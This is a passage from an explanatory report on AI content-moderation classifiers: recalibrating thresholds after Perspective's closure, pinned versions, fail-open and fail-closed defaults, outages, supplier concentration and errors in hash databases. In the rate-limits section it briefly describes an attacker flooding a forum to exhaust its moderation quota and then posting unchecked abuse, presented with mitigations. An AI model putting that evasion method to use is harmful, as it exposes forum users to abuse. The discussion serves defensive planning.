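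Two scores from 0 to 1 can also mean different things. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against a set of comments that was half toxic. Suppose that 70% of comments scoring 0.7 in that set were toxic, which is odds of 7 to 3. On a forum where only 2% of comments are toxic, the odds for a comment with that score are (7/3) × (2/98), or about 0.048, which is a 4.5% chance that the comment is toxic.

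A service's scores can also be more reliable in some categories than in others. OpenAI reports that, in tests from its 2024 release, omni-moderation achieved 0.95 out of 1 at ranking sexual content above other content, but only 0.64 for threatening harassment. Using the same cut-off for every category would probably cause many more errors in some categories than in others.

Thresholds are often hidden in other software. Discourse's guide suggests warning users at about 0.85 and flagging posts at 0.9, but says a forum could go as low as 0.7 with the severe-toxicity model. The comment system Coral uses 0.8 by default, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. An operator who accepted these defaults may not know there is a threshold to change.

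Moderators get used to the scores too. Coral shows them a "Toxic Probability Score" beside each toxic comment, and someone who has worked with it for years probably knows what kind of comment usually scores 0.85. Coral also lets commenters reword anything that scores above the threshold before it goes to a moderator. In a controlled study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment after such feedback. After a switch, moderators and commenters would have to learn what the new classifier flags.

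A deployer also can no longer check old decisions. If a forum bans a user in 2026 and the user appeals in 2027, the forum can produce the score it stored, but nobody can run the same classifier again. A chart of toxic comments per month will jump when the classifier changes, even if people behave as before.

Finally, the classifier may come bundled with another service. A deployer that moves its chat model from Microsoft's Foundry to another cloud loses the built-in filter and the settings it had chosen. It could still use Azure AI Content Safety, but would have to connect it and pay for it separately. Discourse's replacement for Perspective comes with its hosting, so a forum that adopts it would also have to replace the classifier if it moved to another host.

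### Moving a 0.7 threshold to a new classifier

Suppose a forum receives 100,000 comments a month and sends the 2,000 that score at least 0.7 on Perspective to its moderators. It then switches to another classifier that also scores comments from 0 to 1. With the same 0.7 cut-off, the new classifier sends moderators 5,000 comments a month. At 30 seconds per comment, their monthly workload rises from about 17 hours to 42.

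The quickest fix is to raise the cut-off until the new classifier also flags 2,000 comments. The forum can find this cut-off without labelling anything, by scoring a month of comments and taking the score that 2% of them reach. But two classifiers can flag the same number of comments with little overlap, so people still have to judge a sample.

The forum can group the comments by their new score and have moderators label some from each group, because with a purely random sample they would spend most of their time on harmless comments. In this invented example, moderators label 1,700 comments without seeing the scores, which takes about 28 hours at a minute each. The forum then scales up the results from each group to the full month.

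| New classifier's score | Comments in the month | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 800 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 400 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 3,000 | 200 | 20 | 300 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 5,000 | 200 | 8 | 200 |
| Below 0.5 | 90,000 | 900 | 3 | 300 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,700 | 271 | 2,000 |

Adding up the rows gives the results for each cut-off. If the forum still has the Perspective scores for these comments, it can also use the same labels to measure how well the old system worked.

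| Classifier and cut-off | Flagged | Harmful | False alarms | Share of harmful comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 0.7 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 900 | 55% |
| New, 0.9 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 40% |
| New, 0.8 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |
| New, 0.7 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 75% |
| New, 0.5 | 10,000 | 1,700 | 8,300 | 85% |

With a cut-off of 0.8, moderators review as many comments as before and find 100 more harmful ones. Lowering it to 0.7 would catch another 300 harmful comments but add 2,700 false alarms, so it makes sense only if the forum thinks missing a harmful comment is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. A children's forum might well think so and hire more moderators.

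The share of harmful comments caught is less certain than it looks in the table. Moderators found only three harmful comments among the 900 they labelled that scored below 0.5. The total number of harmful comments scoring below 0.5 could therefore be anywhere from about 60 to 870, and the new classifier could be catching between 47% and 68% of all harmful comments at a cut-off of 0.8. Labelling more low-scoring comments would narrow the range.

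The forum should then test its choice on comments from a later week, because it picked 0.8 to suit this sample. It may also need a separate cut-off for each language. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so the old cut-off of 0.7 would have been stricter for German comments.

### Pinned versions and parallel running

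A deployer can avoid surprise changes if the vendor lets it pin a version, which means requesting a particular release of the model by name. OpenAI lists two names for its moderation model: omni-moderation-latest, which can point to a different model after an update, and a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. It says that customers can use such dated snapshots to keep a model's behaviour consistent, and its developer document of June 2026 describes the same dated version. Hartmann and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the service offers only omni-moderation-latest. A deployer that has tuned its thresholds should use the dated name in its code.

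Pinning a model version only postpones the work. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced omni-moderation, which it described as more accurate than its predecessor, especially outside English (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). Customers could stay on the older models at first, but in April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire them, and it ended access on 27 October. OpenAI now marks even the version named text-moderation-stable as deprecated. Six months' notice is far better than the 23 days that Groq gave users of Llama Guard 4, but deployers can decide for themselves when to move only if they have a downloaded copy of the model.

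If a vendor doesn't offer pinned versions, a deployer can at least detect changes. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A forum could rescore a few hundred comments every week, including many near its threshold, where a small change in score alters the decision. If the scores change, the forum has to tune its threshold again. This costs almost nothing, and would have given Lee evidence of when the filter changed.

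Running the old and new classifiers in parallel makes a planned switch safer. For a few weeks, the deployer sends the same messages to both, acts only on the old one's results, and has people review the disagreements. Some disagreements will come from the old service's quirks. Hartmann and colleagues note, for example, that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, so a replacement that scores the whole text may flag abuse at the end of long posts for the first time.

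Testing a new hosted service alongside the old one exposes every message to another company during the test, but a local replacement avoids this. As of early December 2026, Perspective's remaining customers have less than four weeks to collect scores for comparison, and it's too late to ask for a higher quota. At one request a second, scoring a million old comments would take more than 11 days, so a forum with a large archive should start with a sample.

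Public data can help those who miss the deadline. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets with Perspective and released the scores. Anyone can run a new classifier on the same texts and compare its results with Perspective's, though they have to get the texts from the original datasets. A forum's own comments would be a better test because its users may write very differently from the people in those datasets.

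### A common software layer

Deployers can also prepare for a switch by putting a layer of software between the product and the classifier. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail gives many classifiers the same interface, so the deployer's code gets back the same main fields from each one: whether the content is acceptable, an overall score, and the results by category. Changing vendors then takes much less programming.

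The layer doesn't make the scores equivalent, and it adds rules of its own. According to *OpenAI Moderation*, a page of the layer's documentation, the overall score for OpenAI's classifier is the highest score in any category, and the default threshold is 0.5. The layer rejects content if that score is above the threshold or if OpenAI flagged the content. A deployer that raises the threshold to 0.9 to reduce false alarms will therefore still reject everything OpenAI flags. To avoid this, the deployer has to ignore the layer's verdict and apply its own thresholds to the category scores.

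The layer also needs maintenance. Its documentation still lists text-moderation-latest among the supported models, more than a year after OpenAI withdrew it. A deployer that uses a layer like this should still save the vendor's original response and the exact model name with each decision. Otherwise it may not be able to tell later whether a change came from the vendor, the layer or its own settings.

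### Ten requirements for a shared replacement

Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to build and govern a replacement for Perspective, and list ten requirements for it. The requirements are for research tools, but several would also make it easier for a deployer to leave a vendor.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Effect on lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Versions that users can cite and pin | Thresholds keep their meaning |
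| Validity | A clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Easier to match categories |
| Contextuality | Input on the speaker, the target and earlier messages | More data to supply and connect |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree | Clearer meaning for scores |
| Multilinguality | Separate test results for each language | Easier to compare replacements |
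| Independence | Open-source software, separate from vendors and from what it evaluates | Users can keep running it |
| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling rules | Users can inspect, copy and repair it |
| Legitimacy | Definitions worked out with affected communities | Little direct effect |
| Accountability | Continuous audits by outsiders, with published results | Harmful changes are easier to spot |
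| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions | A forced exit is less likely |

Hartmann and colleagues argue that no existing classifier meets both of the first two requirements. They object that open-weight guard models rely on written policies, which people rarely version carefully. Their standard for versioning is stricter than most deployers need. A single company can keep its classifier stable by saving each version of its own policy alongside the weights. It doesn't need everyone else to use the same policy, which would be hard to arrange across a research field.

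The requirements can also conflict with privacy. Judging a comment in context requires giving the classifier more information about the people involved, and publishing details about the labellers reduces their privacy too. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Money is probably the biggest obstacle. Hartmann and colleagues haven't estimated what their replacement would cost, and they point out that research grants rarely last long enough to maintain one. ROOST, the open-source safety organisation from the first section, is a partial model. It has $27 million from backers including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, according to Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*. With several backers, it is less vulnerable than Perspective was to one company's change of plan, but some of those backers also sell or build moderation tools, so it wouldn't fully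 meet the requirement for independence.

A company can hand over a tool instead of closing it, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models for each language and its labelling guidelines. If Jigsaw did, forums could run the final version on their own machines and keep their existing thresholds while they tested a replacement.

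## What happens when the moderation service stops working?

Perspective's customers have had months to prepare for its closure, but an outage usually comes without warning. When a classifier doesn't respond, the deployer's software can fail open, which means letting content through unchecked, or fail closed, which means blocking it.

### What each choice costs

Suppose children send 100,000 messages an hour on a chat app, one message in 10,000 is harmful, and the app's classifier normally catches 90% of the harmful ones. If the classifier is down for an hour and the app fails open, delivering every message unchecked, about nine harmful messages get through that the classifier would have caught. If the app fails closed, delivering nothing, it blocks 99,990 harmless messages. The nine harmful messages could still matter more, because one might come from an adult asking a child to switch to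 another app. Far more than nine could also get through if someone notices that the filter is off. Failing closed is probably the better default here, although it would also cut off a child who was trying to tell a friend about abuse.

A hospital assistant that fails closed can leave a nurse without an answer during a shift. Staff have other ways to look up a dose, so a short outage is usually tolerable. If the assistant fails open, staff get unchecked answers, but a general safety classifier wouldn't catch most wrong doses anyway. Failing open is riskier if patients use the assistant directly or if it can change medical records. A hospital could reasonably let staff lookups fail open and make everything else fail closed.

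Failing closed does little harm to a news forum at first, as long as the forum holds comments instead of deleting them. Failing open puts abuse, and possibly libel, on the publisher's own site. The case for failing closed weakens in a long outage, because few readers come back to discuss yesterday's article.

### What the software does by default

Many deployers never make this choice, because their supplier has already made it. If Microsoft's built-in filter is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response has the status code for success, and the only sign of the failure is an error in the content_filter_results field with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. An earlier version of the page gave the field's name without the final "s",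 so code that checks for only one of the names could miss the error.

Google's Model Armor also fails open when it screens traffic for Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that the platform skips the check if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region, and warns that this can expose unscreened prompts and replies.

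Guardrail software, which connects a product to one or more classifiers, has no common default for when a check fails. LangWatch fails closed, meaning it blocks the request, because a check that can't finish "is not a pass". Mend lets the request continue and records the failure. Fiddler has separate settings for an unreachable service and a failed internal check, as does the Cisco tool for checking AI agents described in *Fail modes*. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to many models and classifiers, has different defaults for different classifiers, as its *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* and *Vigil Guard* show.

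| Software | Default when a check can't run | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's built-in filter | Open | Error field in the response |
| Model Armor on Google's platform | Open | In blocking mode, still reports permission and quota errors |
| Model Armor through LiteLLM, attachments | Closed | Also blocks files over 4 MB |
| Gray Swan through LiteLLM | Open | 30-second time-out |
| Vigil Guard through LiteLLM | Closed | Returns an error |
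| LangWatch | Closed | Waits 5 seconds, or 50 milliseconds for part of a streamed reply |
| Fiddler | Closed if unreachable, open if an internal check fails | Deployer can change either |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Open | Three settings with similar names |
| Mend | Open | Strict mode available |

The same classifier can therefore fail differently depending on how a deployer connects to it. When Model Armor hits an error, Google's own platform lets the prompt through, but LiteLLM blocks the request if the error occurs while scanning an attachment. With Fiddler, a message would get through if a classifier timed out inside the service, though a deployer who sees the "fail_closed" default could assume that it covers every failure.

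TrueFoundry, which sells a similar gateway, suggests that customers start by only logging violations, then block violations but let requests through when the moderation check fails with an error. For customers who need strict compliance, it suggests blocking requests on errors too. This is sensible for an office tool, but a children's app shouldn't launch while only logging violations.

### The arithmetic of two services

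A service that is up 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. Suppose a chatbot uses a model and a separate classifier, each up 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent. If the chatbot fails closed, meaning it stops answering when the classifier is down, it works only when both are up. That is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%, of the time, so it is down for about 17.5 hours a year. If it fails open, meaning it keeps answering without the classifier, it is down for only about 8.8 hours a year but runs unchecked for almost another 8.8.

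Suppose the model and the classifier run on one cloud and always fail together. The chatbot is down for only 8.8 hours, and it never runs unchecked, because the model is also down whenever the classifier is. Real services on a shared cloud fall somewhere in between, since some faults affect only the model or only the classifier.

An independent backup classifier that was up 99% of the time would leave the chatbot with no classifier for only about five minutes a year, but a backup on the same cloud as the main classifier would be useless in a cloud-wide outage. Sharing a cloud matters most for a forum hosted outside it, because people keep posting there even when no AI service is working.

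OpenAI's recent record is closer to the case where moderation and text generation fail together. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's status page, lists eight incidents between 24 July and 30 September 2026 that affected Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces for generating text. Four of them also affected the moderation endpoint, and no listed incident in that period affected moderation but not Chat Completions.

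### Recorded outages

At other times, moderation has failed on its own. In November 2025, customers may have seen more errors than usual from OpenAI's moderation endpoint for just over 36 hours, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025). OpenAI called this a partial outage and didn't give the share of requests that failed. If an average of 24% or more failed, this incident alone used up the downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a year.

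Errors affected OpenAI's moderation endpoint and its image generator, DALL·E, for about 48 minutes on 9 April 2025 (OpenAI, *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API*, 2025). Another moderation incident, on 23 April 2026, lasted 73 minutes, based on the times in Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026). OpenAI fixed it by adding capacity, which suggests that the service was overloaded.

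OpenAI didn't report in its notices whether any content went unchecked. It probably couldn't know, because what happens after an error depends on each customer's software. Some content almost certainly did go unchecked, because much software lets content through by default when a check fails, but there seems to be no public estimate of how much.

A cloud outage can take down several AI services at once. On 7 February 2026, a fault in Microsoft's West US region lasted almost 12 hours and affected Azure OpenAI, according to Pingoru's *Mitigated* (2026). Microsoft's *Mitigated* notice also lists Content Moderator, the predecessor of Azure AI Content Safety, as affected.

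On 29 September 2026, customers in Microsoft's Sweden Central region had intermittent failures for almost six hours across Azure OpenAI, Foundry's models and agents, and Azure AI services (Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026)). Azure AI services include Content Safety, so it may have failed too, but Microsoft doesn't name it.

Using two companies doesn't guarantee independence either. On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and image-moderation requests all had errors during an incident lasting 6 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) attributes it to faulty network maintenance at an unnamed infrastructure provider. The provider was very probably Microsoft, since Petri's *Microsoft* describes an Azure outage in West US that began at the same minute and had the same kind of cause. A deployer in that region using OpenAI's classifier as a backup for Microsoft's might have lost both.

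Barua (2026) found in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* that companies dependent on Azure varied widely in how quickly they acknowledged the problem on their status pages. A deployer should therefore monitor its own error rate instead of waiting for a vendor's announcement.

### Rate limits and time-outs

A moderation service that is running normally can still reject one customer's requests. AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon Bedrock API Error Codes* lists an error for accounts that exceed their quota, and AWS's *apply-guardrail* page refers users of Amazon's standalone filter to the same list. A forum can hit such a limit on its busiest day, when it has the most content to check.

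If a forum fails open, meaning it publishes posts unchecked when moderation is unavailable, an attacker could flood it with harmless posts until it reaches its moderation quota, then post abuse that nobody checks. Limiting how fast each account can post makes this harder. Google's blocking mode returns quota errors instead of skipping the check, which should prevent this attack but could let a flood of posts stop the product from working.

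A service can return a rate-limit error even when the customer hasn't sent too many requests. During an incident on 2 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly rejected requests from its coding tool, Codex, with the standard rate-limit code (OpenAI, 2026). A deployer whose moderation calls got the same false error might waste time looking for a surge in its own traffic.

Slow responses from the classifier also cause problems. TianPan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) warns that deployers usually give the classifier only a fraction of the model's capacity, so the classifier overloads first when traffic rises. The article recommends load testing with the classifier switched on and running independent checks in parallel, so that the user waits only for the slowest one. However, a product that fails closed still needs every check to work.

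The time-out has to suit the classifier. With Gray Swan's default settings in LiteLLM, a user could wait 30 seconds and then get an unchecked reply. LangWatch's 50-millisecond limit for streamed text can be too short. OpenAI's moderation service took 0.34 seconds per prompt in tests by Waibl and colleagues, so a check that relied on it would almost always miss that deadline.

### Faulty updates

On 6 April 2026, the speech-to-text company AssemblyAI made a configuration mistake that caused every transcription job for recorded audio to fail if the content safety check was switched on. The fault lasted 112 minutes, according to AssemblyAI's *Pre-recorded STT requests that include Content Moderation failing* (2026). Jobs without the check presumably still worked, so customers had a good reason to turn it off.

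A customer's filter settings can also stop a product even when its model is working. Khazraie Zamanpour (2026), in *Your request contains invalid content filter policy. Please provide a valid policy*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, reported that all models had started rejecting requests with that message. Creating new content filters avoided the error, but the public replies don't explain what caused it. Microsoft's filter can therefore fail open in an outage but block every request when its configuration is invalid.

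Releasing code gradually doesn't always stop a fault from spreading. Before its cloud outage of 12 June 2025, Google had released new code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during that rollout because only a policy change could trigger it. Google later made such a change with some fields accidentally left blank. The change spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the software that checks quotas, according to Google's report as quoted by Willison (2025). Some models on Vertex AI, Google's AI platform, were still returning errors after most other products had recovered (Pingoru, 2025).

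Services can also fail again soon after they recover. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI reversed a configuration update that had disrupted ChatGPT and its API (OpenAI, 2026). About an hour and a half later, an automated system reinstalled the update and caused a second outage. Pingoru lists moderation among the affected services. A deployer that had switched back to OpenAI's classifier at the first sign of recovery would have had to switch away again.

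A faulty update could also make a classifier label everything "safe" without reporting an error. To catch this, a deployer can send a harmful test message every minute and raise an alarm if the classifier labels it "safe".

### Fallbacks

For live chat, a small local classifier is the most useful fallback because it can judge messages immediately. It can also perform well. Even the smallest Qwen3Guard beat OpenAI's hosted classifier in tests by Waibl and colleagues. The local classifier needs its own thresholds and enough capacity to take over all traffic at once. It should also run on different infrastructure from the main classifier. Sending it a small share of ordinary messages every day would show whether it still works.

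Renting a data-centre GPU as a backup is hard to justify for a few hours of use a year. A small encoder on the deployer's existing servers would cost much less. A deployer that pays for the GPU might do better to use the local classifier as its main one and keep OpenAI's free service as the backup. Messages would then leave its machines only when the local classifier failed.

The switch to a fallback should be automatic. After a few errors, the deployer's software can stop calling the failed service and try again at increasing intervals. This also helps the vendor recover. In the Sweden Central outage, retries from clients added to the load on an already overwhelmed system.

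Forums can hold comments in a queue instead. The forum in the previous section receives 100,000 comments a month, so it would collect about 5,000 in a 36-hour outage. Moderators would need about 42 hours to read them at 30 seconds each. If the forum runs the queue through its classifier after the service recovers, only about 100 comments should need human review, which would take 50 minutes. During the outage, moderators could review comments on that day's biggest stories by hand.

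A product that fails open can also check the messages it let through once the service is working again. It would have to store them until then, and it would find abuse only after people had seen it. But for the tutoring chatbot, finding a student in danger two hours late is much better than never finding them.

Some products can keep running with fewer functions. A children's app could limit users to phrases the company has already approved, and turn off images and messages from strangers. The tutoring chatbot could offer prepared worksheets and show every student a crisis line, since it can't detect which students need one. The hospital assistant could search approved documents without writing new text or changing records. These measures need no second classifier, but someone has to build them before an outage.

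Deployers can test all this by cutting the classifier's connection in a private copy of the product and sending a few messages. They should also slow the classifier down and make it return rate-limit errors, because the software may treat each failure differently.

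## How concentrated is the supply of moderation tools?

A few large companies supply most of the best-known moderation tools, and several of them sell more than one kind. But nobody seems to publish market shares for safety classifiers, so outsiders can't tell how many chatbots or forums one supplier's outage would affect. Better records exist for an older kind of shared tool, the databases of digital fingerprints that companies use to recognise known child abuse images and terrorist material.

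### Who supplies whom

| Company | Hosted classifier | Built-in filter | Open-weight guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | omni-moderation | Optional scores with generated replies | gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Content Safety | On by default in Foundry | – |
| Google | Model Armor; Perspective until 31 December 2026 | Model Armor, on Google's agent platform | ShieldGemma |
| Amazon | Bedrock Guardrails | Bedrock Guardrails, if the customer sets it up | – |
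| Mistral AI | Moderation endpoint | – | – |
| Meta | – | – | Llama Guard |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | – | – | Qwen3Guard |

Microsoft, Google and Amazon also own the clouds that many of the other companies' products run on.

Microsoft says that Azure directly sells models from OpenAI, Cohere, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, and that its filter applies to all the models sold this way except audio models. If the tutoring company replaced an OpenAI model with a DeepSeek one inside Foundry, it would still have the same safety classifier.

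The filter doesn't cover every model in the catalogue. Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, written for an older version of Foundry, extends default protection to all models except audio models, but the company's current overview limits it to models that Azure sells itself. Anthropic operates Claude even when it runs on Azure's hardware, and Anthropic's own safety systems flag content for review, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. In the older version of Foundry, customers could also turn the filter off for individual deployments, and it didn't run when they called a model through certain interfaces, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*.

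Microsoft's classifier also reaches products outside Foundry. agentgateway's *Azure Content Safety* explains how to connect the classifier to a gateway that handles traffic for many models. One business might use this gateway, another might build agents with UiPath, and a third might rent a DeepSeek model from Azure. All three could depend on the same classifier without having compared it with a competitor.

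Open-weight guard models also depend on suppliers, because developers usually make them by training a general-purpose model further to classify content. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard on gpt-oss, Meta built Llama Guard on Llama, and Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma. Smaller teams often start from the same few models, such as Qwen, the base for PolyGuard-Qwen. There are therefore far fewer base models in use than guard models.

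OpenAI has also begun to supply moderation rules. In March 2026 it released safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). The tutoring company could run this model on its own computers without sending messages to anyone and still get both its classifier and its definition of dangerous content from OpenAI. But it could rewrite the policy, and OpenAI couldn't take the model away.

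### Evidence of use

The available figures measure use only indirectly. Hugging Face counts downloads of open models, but one company may download a model hundreds of times through automated software tests, while another may serve millions of users from a single copy. Vendors name some of their customers, usually those that are good for publicity. Perspective's figure of more than 1,000 partners is unusually informative, and Tech Brew found four competing AI developers among Perspective's users in 2023.

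The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to file a statement of reasons in a public database when they remove or restrict content. Platforms have to report whether they used automation to find the content and to decide what to do about it, but not who made the software, so the database can't be used to work out a supplier's market share.

The best survey covers only child protection. The figures below come from the *Annual transparency report 2025* of the Tech Coalition, an alliance of 60 technology companies that work together against online child sexual abuse. Of these companies, 57 answered the alliance's questions for 2025.

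| Tool | Kind | Members using it, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's PhotoDNA | Image fingerprints | 37 |
| Thorn's Safer Hash | Image fingerprints | 21 |
| A member's own system | Image fingerprints | 17 |
| PDQ | Image fingerprints | 13 |
| Thorn's Safer Hash | Video fingerprints | 15 |
| Google's CSAI Match | Video fingerprints | 12 |
| PhotoDNA for Video | Video fingerprints | 10 |
| Any supplier | Image classifiers | 41 |
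| Any supplier | Video classifiers | 32 |
| Any supplier | Grooming classifiers | 12 |

PhotoDNA is clearly the most widely used tool, at 65% of these companies, but many of them use more than one. The four image-fingerprint rows add up to 88, so at least some members would still have a working check if PhotoDNA failed.

The number of coalition members using classifiers on images rose from 13 in 2022 to 41, partly because the coalition grew. The report doesn't break the 41 down by supplier, so the figure doesn't show whether they all built their own classifiers or all rent the same one. Members of a child-safety coalition are also likely to have better tools than the average forum.

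### Security companies buying guardrail firms

Deployers that didn't want to rely on OpenAI or a cloud company could once choose among several independent firms selling guardrails for AI applications, but larger security companies have bought many of these firms since 2024. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* gives the prices and purposes of the deals. The five prices in the table, two of them approximate, total about $1.9 billion.

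| Firm | Buyer | Date | Price | Where it was to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | About $500 million | Model testing in Cisco's security cloud |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed 22 July 2025 | $650 million | Prisma AIRS, a security platform for AI |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million | F5's application-security products |
| Lakera | Check Point | Agreed 16 September 2025, since completed | About $300 million | Check Point's Infinity platform |
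| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $260 million | CrowdStrike's Falcon platform |

Cato Networks also bought Aim Security in September 2025, as the journalist Otto reported at the time.

Protect AI's chief executive became a vice-president for product at Prisma AIRS, according to DBTA's *Palo Alto Networks Officially Acquires Protect AI*. Check Point planned to combine Lakera's technology with Infinity and make Lakera the basis of a new AI security centre (ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle*). BELLS-O, the 2026 comparison of safety classifiers, included Lakera Guard, so Lakera's customers probably didn't have to switch products straight away. It is harder to know how long each buyer will keep selling the product it acquired separately.

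These deals concentrated the market less than the list suggests, because six different companies each bought one firm, leaving customers with six suppliers to choose from. The bigger change is that the guardrail now comes as part of a large security package, which makes it harder to replace one without the other. Much of what these firms sold protects against prompt injection and data leaks, which is little use to a forum looking for abusive comments.

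Palo Alto Networks' later purchase of Portkey, in 2026, could matter more. Portkey makes a gateway between applications and AI models, and Palo Alto Networks now describes it as the gateway for Prisma AIRS. Deployers often adopt a gateway to make changing suppliers easy, but a guardrail vendor that owns the gateway has a reason to make its own guardrail the easiest one to connect.

### How fingerprint databases work

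Companies were sharing moderation infrastructure long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find copies of known child abuse images. PhotoDNA turns each image into a hash, a string of numbers that works like a fingerprint.

A simple fingerprint might divide a picture into 64 squares and record a 1 for each square brighter than the picture's average and a 0 for each darker one. Resizing the picture might change two of the 64 digits, whereas an unrelated picture would differ in about half. A company could then treat an upload as a match if its fingerprint differs from a listed one in five digits or fewer. A higher limit would catch copies that had been edited more heavily, but it would also match more innocent pictures. PhotoDNA and PDQ use more elaborate calculations based on the same principle.

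The fingerprints are useful only with a list to compare them to. In the United States, the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) maintains one. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, maintains another, which 22 of the Tech Coalition's 57 respondents use. People at the IWF look at every item, grade its severity, and have a separate team check a share of their work. They assessed 514,831 images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, of which 317,101 were new, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*.

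Victims can also add entries. NCMEC's Take It Down service converts a person's own intimate images from childhood into hashes and shares the hashes with participating companies. It received more than 166,000 hashes in 2024, according to Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit founded by technology companies, runs a database of hashes of terrorist material submitted by its member companies. GIFCT (2025) counted about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024, representing some 408,000 distinct items. Nearly all are images or videos, and only about 200 are texts. GIFCT had 33 members then and gained seven more in 2025, including Anthropic, Roblox and TikTok (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026).

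### Wrong entries and how they spread

NCMEC hired the outsourcing company Concentrix to check its whole list in late 2023. According to Concentrix (2024), nine moderators reviewed 538,922 images and videos twice each and found 59 problems, or about one in 9,100. They judged that 50 didn't meet the legal definition of child pornography. Another five were cartoons, two were damaged videos, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the person in the remaining two was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days.

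This error rate is impressively low, but the moderators worked fast. They spent 40–65% of their working week on reviews for eight weeks. If all nine worked eight-hour days throughout, they had about four to six seconds per review, and 60% of the items were videos. They also knew that NCMEC had already judged every item to be illegal, which may have made them quicker to agree. They found only two people of uncertain age among half a million files, which seems low unless NCMEC lists only very clear cases.

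The audit checked only whether the entries belonged on the list, not how often an innocent photograph's fingerprint is close enough to a listed one to count as a match. That rate depends on the software and on how close a match each company requires.

Terrorist material is harder to judge, because the same video can be propaganda on one page and evidence in a news report on another. Among the hashes in GIFCT's database that are labelled by type of behaviour, 76% are for glorifying terrorist acts. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2024. Most of that feedback was agreement, but it is little evidence about the other 98%. There appears to be no public audit of GIFCT's entries as thorough as NCMEC's. A review that GIFCT commissioned from terrorism researchers led to recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which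 GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025 (GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*).

Suppose a moderator at a video site mistakes a documentary about a bombing for propaganda and submits its hash to GIFCT's shared database. A forum that belongs to GIFCT downloads the hash, finds a match when a user posts the documentary, and deletes the post. The user appeals and the forum restores it. The forum can record its disagreement in the database, but the company that submitted the hash decides whether to withdraw it. Until it does, every other member can make the same mistake.

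GIFCT stores only hashes, so it can't settle the matter by looking at the video, and the video site may have deleted its copy. Each member decides what to do about a match, so the forum could have avoided the mistake by having a person watch the documentary before deleting it. But a company with millions of uploads may not check every match.

One wrong entry in a database of prohibited content can cause many wrongful removals, even within a single company. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because it matched an image in one of the company's banks of prohibited content. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

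About 210 appeals succeeded against removals caused by a single entry, and Meta had no process that connected them. The Board also criticised Meta for not measuring how accurate its banks were for each of its rules. The civil-liberties group CDT (2022) asked how the cartoon had got into the bank and whether anyone could appeal against an entry, rather than a removal. Meta later began testing a tool that uses successful appeals to find wrong entries, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

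Errors in child abuse lists could have worse consequences, because a match can lead to a report to the authorities. The phone-forensics company Cellebrite has built NCMEC's list into software that police use to search seized devices, according to Forensic Magazine's *Using the NCMEC Hash Value List*. An investigator who opens the file should notice a wrong entry, but by then the owner may have lost an account or come under suspicion.

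### The case for sharing

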